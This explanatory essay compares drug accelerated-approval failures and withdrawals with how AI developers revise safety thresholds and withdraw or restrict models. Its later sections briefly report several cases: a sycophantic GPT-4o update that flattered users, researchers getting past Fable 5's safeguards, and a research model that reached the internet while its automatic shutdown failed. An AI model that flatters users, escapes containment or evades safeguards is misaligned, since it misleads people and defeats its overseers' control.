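Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45 are Sarepta's drugs for two genetic forms of Duchenne muscular dystrophy. They work the same way as Exondys 51, and the FDA gave them accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021 because they raised dystrophin. The confirmatory trial, ESSENCE, took nine years. Two-thirds of the boys in it received one of the drugs for 96 weeks and the rest a placebo (NeurologyLive, *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, 2026). The main endpoint was how fast the boys could climb four steps.

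In March 2026, Sarepta (2026) reported a difference of 0.06 steps per second in favour of the drugs, with a P-value of 0.309. This means that if the drugs did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur about 31% of the time; the usual limit is 5%. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from about −0.06 to 0.18. The trial is therefore compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The boys' walking and running tests showed no significant benefit either, although their dystrophin rose.

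Sarepta then excluded the 23 boys, out of 225, whose first climbing test had taken place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The difference doubled to 0.12, with a P-value of 0.050. Sarepta had already tried once to remove the effects of the pandemic, in November 2025, by excluding 57 boys whose treatment overlapped with the pandemic. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial* gives the result of that analysis as 0.11, with a P-value of 0.09.

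A P-value of 0.050 is weaker evidence when it comes from an analysis that someone chose after seeing the data. Suppose a company tests a useless drug in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false success. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Analyses of the same boys overlap, so the increase in ESSENCE would be smaller, but the chance of a false success is still higher than 5%.

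The difference was 0.12 among the other 202 boys and 0.06 in the whole group, so among the 23 excluded boys, those on the drugs must have done roughly 0.47 steps per second worse than those on placebo. Missed doses shouldn't cause such a gap, because they should only make a drug look more like a placebo. Distorted first measurements could produce it by chance, which is a fair reason to distrust these boys' results. But chance could have shifted the result of so small a group in either direction, and Sarepta excluded the boys after the results were known. It could have avoided most of this doubt by writing the exclusion rule in 2020 or 2021, when it knew about the pandemic but not the outcome.

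Sarepta had also replaced the original main endpoint, a six-minute walking test, less than a year before the results. Such a change does little damage if nobody has yet seen which group is doing better. The trial failed on the new endpoint and would have failed on the walking test too.

Sarepta has serious arguments. Boys missed doses during the pandemic and were largely confined to their homes, which affected their fitness. The disease progresses at very different rates, and each drug suits so few patients that another large trial would be hard to run. Sarepta also cites studies of the drugs in ordinary use, including one in which Vyondys 53 was associated with a 7.5-year delay in needing a ventilator at night. But these studies compare treated boys with patients outside the trial, who may have differed in other ways.

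According to BioPharma Dive (2025), Sarepta's chief executive, Doug Ingram, told analysts that when the FDA approved Vyondys 53, the agency said it would seek withdrawal only if "no relevant analysis would confirm a clinical benefit". If his account is right, this test would be very hard to fail, because a trial with several endpoints and many possible subgroups will usually yield at least one favourable analysis.

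Sarepta announced in June 2026 that the FDA had accepted its applications for full approval and was due to decide by 28 February 2027. Sarepta has some reason for hope, because the FDA fully approved the company's gene therapy Elevidys after its trial missed its main goal.

### Ocaliva

Ocaliva (obeticholic acid), made by Intercept, treats primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease that gradually destroys the small bile ducts in the liver. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in May 2016, and the EU authorised it conditionally that December. The evidence was a fall in two blood markers of liver damage. Nearly half the patients on the drug reached the target for these markers, compared with 10% on placebo. About 93% of the patients had early disease, yet the FDA approved the drug for every stage.

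Reports of deaths and liver failure followed, mostly in patients with advanced disease who had taken too high a dose of Ocaliva. The FDA added its most serious warning in 2018, and in 2021 it told doctors not to give the drug to several groups with advanced disease. Intercept was already running a placebo-controlled confirmatory trial, COBALT, and the new restriction covered about 55% of the trial's patients. Patients could also get Ocaliva outside the trial. Intercept ended COBALT in December 2021 because a long placebo-controlled trial no longer seemed feasible with treatments on sale, according to *Obeticholic Acid and Other Farnesoid-X-Receptor (FXR) Agonists*.

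The FDA had allowed Intercept to widen the main endpoint before anyone saw the results, so that more events would count and the trial would be more likely to detect a benefit. Intercept also ran an observational study, HEROES, using American insurance claims and other records to compare treated patients with untreated ones. The table combines figures from the FDA (2024) briefing for its advisers and EMA's *Ocaliva*. A hazard ratio below 1 favours the drug.

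| Analysis | Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| COBALT, as the EMA reported it | Death, liver transplant or liver decompensation | 1.01 (0.68–1.51) |
| COBALT, widened endpoint | The same, plus further liver-related outcomes | 0.84 (0.61–1.16) |
| COBALT, all patients | Death or transplant | 1.18 (0.72–1.93) |
| COBALT, patients still eligible after 2021 | Death or transplant | 4.77 (1.03–22.09) |
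| HEROES, Intercept's analysis | Death, transplant or decompensation | 0.37 (0.14–0.75) |
| HEROES, FDA's analysis | Death or transplant | 0.80 (0.45–1.38) |

Intercept considered COBALT uninterpretable and emphasised the 0.37 from HEROES, which would mean that the drug prevented almost two-thirds of these events. The FDA doubted that the two groups in HEROES were comparable. Insurance codes did not reliably show who had the disease, who had responded poorly to the standard drug or whose liver had failed. Intercept had considered two other patient databases, but one was too small and the other had obvious data problems.

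The analysis also stopped following treated patients once they quit taking Ocaliva. Suppose the drug does nothing, and 20 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 untreated patients eventually suffer liver failure. If 12 of those 20 treated patients feel worse and quit the drug before their livers fail, the analysis counts only eight failures among the treated and all 20 among the untreated. The drug then seems to prevent 60% of failures. Statisticians call this informative censoring. When the FDA kept counting after treatment ended, and used only death and transplant as outcomes, the apparent benefit shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

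In September 2024, the agency's advisers voted 13 to 1 that the evidence did not verify a benefit, and 10 to 1, with three abstentions, that the balance of benefit and risk was unfavourable, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Gastrointestinal Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). Some members found it suspicious that the treated and untreated groups in HEROES had diverged within about six months, which suggested that the groups had differed from the start. Intercept replied in its *Company Statement on FDA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) that the vote did not reflect the drug's value to patients or eight years of experience with it.

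The hazard ratio of 4.77 calls for some of the same caution as Sarepta's 0.12, because the FDA defined that group of patients after the trial had begun and the confidence interval is very wide. But a regulator can reasonably act on weaker evidence of harm than it would accept as proof of benefit, particularly when the benefit remains unproven.

In Europe, the EMA's committee recommended revoking Ocaliva's authorisation in June 2024, and the Commission revoked it on 30 August. Five days later the president of the EU's General Court suspended the Commission's decision, then cancelled the suspension on 26 November. ADVANZ PHARMA's *The conditional marketing authorisation for OCALIVA® across the EU and EEA* (2024), a statement by the drug's European seller, confirms that the revocation was then in force. The company's court action to annul the revocation continued, according to Chambers' *EU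 General Court Bars Patient Association From Challenging Medicine Authorisation Refusal*.

The FDA refused full approval for Ocaliva (obeticholic acid), a drug for primary biliary cholangitis, in November 2024, but it stayed on sale in the United States under its accelerated approval, Pharmaceutical Technology reported. A month later the agency warned of serious liver injury, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Intercept withdrew the drug from the US market only in September 2025, when the FDA asked it to, and said it still believed in the drug, according to ConsultantLive's *Intercept Voluntarily Withdraws Obeticholic Acid (Ocaliva) for PBC From US Market*. British regulators have kept it on the market, according to *Optimizing Care in Primary Biliary Cholangitis*.

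The European and American regulators both concluded that the trial had not confirmed a benefit. The withdrawal came ten months after the FDA refused full approval because, under American law, a drug keeps its provisional approval by default until someone acts to end it.

### Full approval without longer or better lives

A regulator can also resolve an unclear result in the company's favour by accepting another surrogate. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 43% of them, according to The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years*. Trials had shown neither for 41%, and results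 for the other 15% were not available.

AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the FDA had nevertheless withdrawn only 22% of the uses. Of the 48 conversions to full approval in the wider study, 29 relied on surrogate measures, according to Maestro Database's 2024 summary. A company can therefore meet its obligation and earn full approval while patients still do not know whether the drug helps them live longer or better.

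Later research found similar results. In Naci and colleagues' Medicare sample, only 27 of the 90 uses had evidence of longer survival. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* counts 167 cancer uses approved early between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval and 31 had been withdrawn. More than three-quarters of the resolved cases therefore ended in full approval, but that share would be a misleading measure of how many drugs work.

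Sometimes the confirmatory trial addresses a different question from the one the original approval left open. Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit* quotes Edward Cliff, one of the researchers, on three drugs whose approved uses later changed, including ibrutinib in mantle cell lymphoma. The changes left questions about the original uses unanswered.

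European evidence instead measures how much a drug adds to existing treatments. In *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval or Conditional Marketing Authorization*, Vokinger, Kesselheim and colleagues (2022) used ratings by German, French and Canadian agencies. They counted a drug as having high added value if at least one agency rated its contribution as moderate or better. Of 56 rated drugs with EU conditional authorisation, 21 (37.5%) met this generous standard. The share was 31% for cancer drugs and 53% for the others.

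A low rating at approval may reflect thin evidence rather than a poor drug, in which case ratings should improve as studies finish. But when Vokinger and colleagues included the agencies' later reassessments, only one more drug, the lung cancer treatment ceritinib, moved into the high group.

### How a trial can miss a real benefit

Drug companies reply that survival is an unfair test when patients in the comparison group later receive the new drug. This crossover can hide a large benefit, but it is often the ethical choice, since few doctors would withhold a promising drug from a patient whose cancer is growing.

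Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, so that a trial needs about 380 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 60% of the comparison group switch to the drug almost immediately and benefit equally, the death rates in the two groups differ by only 12%. With 380 deaths, the trial would then have about a 23% chance of detecting the benefit, and it would need about 2,000 deaths to bring that chance back to 80%.

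Crossover can explain why a trial missed a benefit, but it isn't evidence that the benefit exists. It also makes the groups look more alike, so it can't easily explain a result that suggests harm, such as the excess of transplants and deaths in COBALT. A company that expects many patients to switch can plan for it by enlarging the trial or by measuring quality of life before the switch. If the company raises the problem only after a disappointing result, a regulator has less reason to be lenient.

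Regulators have also restricted or removed drugs that later proved useful. The FDA gave Iressa (gefitinib) accelerated approval for lung cancer in 2003, after it shrank tumours in about one patient in ten. A trial of nearly 1,700 patients then found no significant gain in survival, and in 2005 the agency limited the drug to people who were already benefiting from it.

By then researchers had discovered that tumours with certain mutations in the EGFR gene responded unusually well. In a later trial, IPASS, Iressa roughly halved the rate of cancer progression or death compared with chemotherapy among patients with the mutations, but nearly tripled it among those without them. The FDA approved Iressa again in 2015, for patients with the mutations. The first trial's result was correct for the average patient, but it didn't reveal that the drug worked well for one group. A similar drug, erlotinib,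 was on sale in the meantime, so the restriction probably harmed American patients less than the ten-year gap suggests.

Blenrep (belantamab mafodotin), GSK's drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, left the market and later returned. American and European regulators had given it early approval in 2020 for patients who had already tried several treatments. In its confirmatory trial, the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 11.2 months with Blenrep and 7 months with standard treatment. But the measure agreed in advance was the hazard ratio, which compares the groups over the whole trial, and it was 1.03, or almost no difference. If GSK had been free to choose its measure after seeing the results, it could have reported a gain of about four months.

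GSK began withdrawing Blenrep from the American market in November 2022, and the EU later declined to renew its authorisation. The drug then did much better in combination with two others. Patients on that combination went a median of 36.6 months before their disease progressed or they died, compared with 13.4 months for those on a standard combination. European and American regulators approved Blenrep for use in combinations in 2025.

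A promising subgroup in a failed trial is a good reason to run another study, but a poor reason for full approval without strong independent evidence. Sarepta could cite Iressa as proof that some patients may benefit from a drug that failed its trial, but researchers tested the idea about EGFR on new patients, and GSK ran new trials of its combinations. The exclusion of some boys in ESSENCE also does not identify a type of patient whom a doctor could choose to treat.

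### When AI developers revise their own thresholds

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold. The developers usually write the thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results themselves. They can also change their frameworks, and several did in 2025 and 2026.

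In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, explaining that rules about how its models behave and how people may use them were a better way to handle it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, because a highly persuasive model could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI's revision also allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

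On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later, it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The narrower standard may be sensible, because insiders are very hard to guard against. But when a developer changes a standard just before having to meet it, the change looks as if it was made to fit the result.

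In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy much more extensively. The earlier version had committed it to pausing training or holding back a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version replaced that commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would determine the pace of AI development.

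Anthropic acknowledged that its quick tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but did not show that it was high either. Its old policy had assumed that tests would place a model clearly on one side of a threshold. The company had supported a longer laboratory trial, the AI equivalent of a drug's confirmatory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

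Developers have handled some unclear cases by defaulting to caution. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence. Both developers could still release their products with the added safeguards. The default is harder to keep when the required safeguards do not exist yet or when the only safe response is to stop.

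Some revision is desirable, because a threshold set in 2023 may measure the wrong thing in 2026, and freezing every threshold would force developers to keep using tests they know are poor. But letting a developer apply a new threshold to the model that prompted it is dangerous, so a change should normally apply only to later models. The developer should also publish the current model's results under both the old and new thresholds.

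### Rules to fix before a provisional release

The earlier coding assistant example shows what such rules might contain. Suppose the regulator will tolerate a loss of at most 0.2 standard deviations in junior programmers' scores on the test without AI. Because the programmers work in teams, the 570 people in each group provide only as much information as about 390 independent people would. The 95% interval would therefore extend about 0.14 standard deviations either side of the result.

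| Outcome | Where the 95% interval lies | Measured loss | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Wholly below 0.2 | Below 0.06 | Full permission |
| Unclear | Includes 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.34 | No new employers; one larger study, with a fixed date |
| Fail | Wholly above 0.2 | Above 0.34 | Sales to employers end after three months' notice |

The unclear range is wide, even though the study is large enough by the usual standard. If the true loss were 0.1, half the limit, the study would come out unclear about 70% of the time. Quadrupling the number of participants would narrow the range to between 0.13 and 0.27. A regulator that works this out before release can demand a larger study, accept the uncertainty, or define failure more strictly, for example as any measured loss above 0.2.

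The rule for unclear results affects how carefully a developer designs its study. If permission continues indefinitely after an unclear result, a developer that fears a bad result has a reason to run a small, noisy study. If permission ends, the developer has a reason to fund a precise study, but users may lose a product that was doing them no harm. For skill loss, a reasonable compromise is to allow one more study under tighter limits and end permission if that result is also unclear. For help with biological weapons, the developer should withhold the capability if the result before release is unclear.

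A regulator or an independent panel, rather than the developer, should decide which outcome was reached, with a deadline and published reasons. That body also needs the underlying data, since the FDA could not have tested Intercept's figure of 0.37 from a summary. The rules should set in advance how the analysis will treat people who stop using the product, switch to a rival or miss a test, and how it will treat disruptions such as a pandemic or a new model version.

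If something unforeseen happens, the developer can propose a change before it sees the results, and the panel can accept or refuse it. Any analysis the developer thinks of afterwards can support an application for a new study. If the new study succeeds, the product can return, as Iressa and Blenrep did.

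## Withdrawing or restricting a released product

A drug can stay on the market after regulators decide it has failed. Most American companies give up an accelerated approval when the FDA asks them to, but a company that refuses can keep selling the drug while it appeals. How long it can do so depends on the legal procedure and on how soon the agency is willing to start it.

### The American procedure before and after 2022

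To withdraw an approval under the old rules, the FDA had to notify the company of its proposal and offer a hearing. If the company accepted, both sides argued their case in public before the commissioner decided. The rules set no deadline for the hearing. Conti (2024) writes in *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* that the FDA usually avoided this procedure by privately pressing companies to withdraw.

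FDORA replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner, or with a senior official who had no part in the proposal. The FDA can use this procedure on any of four grounds:

- The company did not carry out a required study with due diligence.
- The study failed to confirm the predicted benefit.
- Other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective.
- The company promoted the drug with false or misleading material.

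The agency must also explain its proposal and invite public comment. Its draft guidance of December 2024 allows 30 days for comments. A company that has already argued its case before an advisory committee would need a good reason to add new evidence on appeal.

Conti doubts this will be quick. Under the draft, the FDA discusses its concerns with the company and then consults its advisers before it makes a formal proposal, so much of the delay can come before the official timeline begins.

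The FDA also has few options between making a request and withdrawing a drug. FDORA allows fines of up to $10 million, but a later Supreme Court decision suggests that only a court can impose them. In November 2023 the agency consulted its advisers about two drugs for rare cancers, whose confirmatory studies had been running for more than 14 and nine years, respectively. It left both drugs on the market and asked how to speed up the studies.

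### How a one-year authorisation can last ten years

In Europe, a conditional authorisation expires unless the Commission renews it, but it stays valid while a renewal application is pending. If the EMA's committee recommends against renewal, the company can ask it to re-examine the case. The Commission then decides, and the company can challenge the decision in court, as Ocaliva's European seller did.

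Translarna (ataluren), PTC Therapeutics' drug for one genetic form of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received conditional authorisation in July 2014. Its first confirmatory trial missed its main goal in October 2015. The EMA kept the drug on the market and required another trial, which also missed its main goal in June 2022.

The committee recommended against renewal in September 2023 and again in January 2024. The Commission then sent the case back for further assessment, which was unusual. The committee reached the same conclusion twice more, and the Commission refused renewal in March 2025. EU law still let individual countries keep supplying patients already taking the drug.

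### Three companies that refused

Companies have appealed only three FDA proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. The table lists these three cases alongside Translarna. The last column measures Translarna's time from the committee's first recommendation against renewal.

| Drug | Bad result | Removal | Months from bad result to removal | Months from formal proposal to removal |
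|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, for breast cancer | November 2009, when the company submitted its trials | November 2011 | 24 | 11 |
| Makena | March 2019 | April 2023 | 49 | 30 |
| Pepaxto | July 2021, when the FDA issued a warning | February 2024 | 31 | 7 |
| Translarna (EU) | June 2022, second trial | March 2025 | 33 | 18 |

The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer in 2008 after one trial in which it delayed the disease's progression by more than five months. In later trials, the delay was between about one and three months, and patients did not live longer. Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed cited the withdrawal of this approval as an example of the accelerated pathway working as intended, even though Genentech fought it for most of a year.

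Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In its confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. The company argued that most of the women lived in Eastern Europe and had a lower risk than American patients. The FDA took 19 months to propose withdrawal and another two years to hold the hearing. In March 2023 the drug's owner, Covis, offered to withdraw it gradually so that women could finish their treatment, but the FDA ended the approval at once.

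In the confirmatory trial of Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma drug, patients who took it lived a median of 19.8 months, compared with 25 months for those on an existing drug. The maker, Oncopeptides, stopped selling it in the United States in October 2021 and agreed to withdraw it, but reversed that decision three months later. European regulators reviewed the same trial and approved the drug in 2022 for a narrower group of patients.

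Pepaxto is the only one of the three that the FDA removed under FDORA, and seven months is a clear improvement on 30. But the agency had waited two years before making its proposal, and the company had no American sales left to protect. The FDA has not yet used the faster procedure against a company with a best-selling drug and a reason to use every appeal.

### Withdrawals are becoming faster

The FDA withdrew accelerated approval for six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and for 25 since, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. They also cite a separate analysis in which the average time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. That average, like the one for conversions, excludes unresolved cases. The rise in withdrawals is better evidence of change, although there were also more approvals to withdraw.

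The FDA had begun pressing companies about cancer drugs with unconfirmed benefits before Congress passed FDORA, so the law was not the only cause of the withdrawals. Most were voluntary. Gilead, for example, gave up Trodelvy's approval for bladder and related cancers after talks with the agency.

Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, shows how quickly the FDA can withdraw an approval when the company cooperates. The FDA approved it in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that patients who took it alone in the confirmatory trial lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on standard chemotherapy. The patients on Zepzelca alone had far fewer severe side effects, but the trial's goal was longer survival. Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced the result on 12 June 2026,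 and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September.

Doctors could prescribe the drug for this use for six years before those three and a half months, so most of the patients' exposure came during the wait for the trial. Jazz also had less to lose than a company with a single product, because it can still sell Zepzelca for another stage of the same cancer.

Doctors often prescribe a drug less for a use before the regulator withdraws approval for it. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research by Catherine Hwang and colleagues on four cancer uses that lost accelerated approval while the drugs stayed on sale for other diseases. Formal withdrawal took between one and 47 months. The researchers concluded that use fell after the failed trials, although doctors could still prescribe the drugs off-label (for a use the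 FDA has not approved). They could not tell how much of the fall was due to doctors reading the results and how much to insurers refusing to pay. Some use continued after withdrawal.

Publishing a bad result promptly may therefore protect patients sooner than a legal order would. This works only when doctors accept the result and have another treatment to offer, and neither was true for Elevidys.

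### Elevidys

Elevidys is Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A single infusion, which costs $3.2 million, delivers a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. Doctors cannot remove the gene afterwards. The FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk, although the therapy had missed the main functional goal of an earlier trial.

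The confirmatory trial also missed its goal that October. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys improved by 2.6 points and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results looked better on some other measures, such as how long a boy took to stand up. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that the trial was not designed to support conclusions about these measures, but families said the improvements mattered. In June 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

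In the first half of 2025, two patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment with Sarepta's gene therapy. Sarepta stopped shipments for such patients on 15 June. BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle* recounts that in mid-July the press reported a third death, in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same viral technology. Sarepta had held a call with investors the day before and had not mentioned the death.

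On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused to stop supplying patients who could walk, because none of the three patients who died could walk. Three days later it agreed to pause all shipments from the evening of 22 July. Parents campaigned to restore access. Conservative commentators attacked Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, and he left the agency at the end of the month, as Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025) reports. He returned to the agency in August.

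By then the FDA had partly reversed itself. On 28 July it let Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk, and in November it removed patients who could not walk from the approved label. Elevidys therefore lost the use that was still provisional and kept the one with full approval.

In 2024 the FDA fully approved the drug for patients who could walk, although its trial had missed its main goal. The agency could therefore no longer use the expedited withdrawal procedure for those patients, and analysts told BioSpace that an ordinary withdrawal could take years. A request to Sarepta was much faster, but it came without the notice, published grounds or appeal that a formal proposal would have involved. The analysts also said that the agency had known about the third death since 3 July and seemed to be reacting to the publicity. The FDA may have had good reasons to worry about a product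 that had killed two people, but it had not explained them in enough detail for families to examine them or Sarepta to respond.

### Why users and revenue protect a product

At the 2011 hearing on Avastin, women with breast cancer said the drug was keeping them alive. Some of them may have been right, because a drug with no average benefit can still help a few patients. But people the drug had harmed were less likely to be there, and some would never have known the drug was the cause. An official who removes a product faces angry users immediately and gets little credit for preventing deaths.

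Continued sales give the company a reason to appeal even when it expects to lose. At the monthly profit of $20 million in the earlier example, a 30-month appeal would be worth up to $600 million, and a seven-month appeal up to $140 million. Falling prescriptions would reduce both figures. The incentive would largely disappear if sales stopped during the appeal, or if a company that lost had to give up its profits from that period.

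A small company may have no other product to rely on. Sarepta's shares started 2025 at $125 and were below $13 after the halt to shipments, so its managers could hardly treat the FDA's request as a routine label change.

### Switching off a hosted model

AI developers can remove a product much faster if it runs on their own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

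The rollback was quick for reasons that will not always apply. Users noticed the fault within hours and complained in public. OpenAI controlled every copy of the model, had the old version ready and needed nobody's permission to restore it. It also lost little money, since its customers still had a product.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A model that flatters people tends to do well when judged by whether users like it, and its popularity also makes it harder to remove later.

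In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and according to VentureBeat, some had formed strong emotional bonds with the model or relied on it in their work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. These parents and the protesting users held opposing views of the same product, much as families disagreed over Elevidys.

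OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), though that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The company had also given newer models more of the warmth that people missed. Waiting for use to fall made the removal easier and is a reasonable way to retire an old product, but a regulator could not wait six months for users to lose interest in a dangerous one.

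### Restricting a model

A developer can also keep a model available while blocking some users or some kinds of request. This resembles a drug label that excludes certain patients. Doctors can ignore such a label, but a developer can enforce its restrictions through software, provided it has built the necessary controls.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the American government sent it an export control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

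Amazon researchers had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report had reached the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company examined the report and found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same software flaws.

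Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the suspension ended in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding work than before.

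A narrow restriction would have been much less disruptive than a complete shutdown of nearly three weeks. A regulator that wants this option should require the developer to show, before release, that it can restrict a model by country, type of customer or subject, and should test those controls like any other safeguard.

### When other products depend on the model

Many people use a model through software that another company has built on it. The model's developer may not know what that software does or who would be harmed if it stopped working. Londoño argues that uncertainty like that created by the Fable 5 episode can disrupt businesses worldwide that rely on these models.

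Substituting another model may keep software running, but it does not ensure that the software still works properly. A hospital that has tested a note-taking tool with one model would have to test it again with the replacement. OpenAI gives organisations temporary access to some older models while they adapt their work, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A transition period like this suits a product that has failed a study of slow harm, such as the loss of programmers' skills. In an emergency there may be no time for one, so businesses that provide essential services should have a tested fallback before they adopt a new model.

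Removing a model from its best-known product may also leave it in use elsewhere. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available through its API, which lets software developers connect their own programs to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already started building their own versions of their favourite chatbot. Continued access did not matter much for an ordinary retirement, but a safety order would have to name every route to the model, including cloud companies that sell access to it.

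### Weights that people have downloaded

Nobody can switch off a model that runs on other people's computers. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made this point about the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could not have rolled back if the model had been open.

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and took them down within about a day because the team had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and soon reposted them. The mistake seems to have done little harm, but the files would have spread in the same way if the missed test had concerned biological weapons.

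Drug recalls also miss some pills, but those eventually run out or expire. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% delete it when the developer asks. The other 1,000 can still make as many copies as they like, so even a recall that reaches almost everyone may achieve little.

Websites can still stop distributing the model's files, cloud companies can refuse to run it, and the developer can publish a safer version. These steps would stop most casual users and respectable businesses. But they work worst on people who want the model for its dangerous abilities, because those people have the strongest reason to keep a copy.

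### Fast switches and slow decisions

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built, which tracks the jobs running its research models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each time a job requests more output, the software checks whether the job still has permission, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses the request. The models OpenAI offers to the public have a separate shutdown process.

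OpenAI had learned that automatic shutdowns need testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a monitor raised an alert about a research model that had reached the internet, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to act. Makena's withdrawal took a day to carry out, after a four-year dispute over whether to withdraw it. A faster way of carrying it out would not have shortened that dispute. An AI regulator needs the legal power to order a halt, a standard for when to use that power, and officials who are prepared to use it.

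In June 2026 the government had to rely on export law for its authority. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of such powers in this way. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so the order concerned nationality even though the worry was about hacking. Several of the bills in Congress would provide a more suitable power, but none had become law by early December.

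The order was also not based on an agreed standard. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that it came without a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying the same, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that the abilities described in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge.

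In the government's defence, officials could not know in the first few hours whether the same technique would unlock something worse. A short suspension does less harm than a permanent ban if it turns out to be a mistake, so weaker evidence can justify it. But nothing obliged the government to put its reasons in writing, hear Anthropic's response or decide by a set date. The suspension ended through private negotiation instead.

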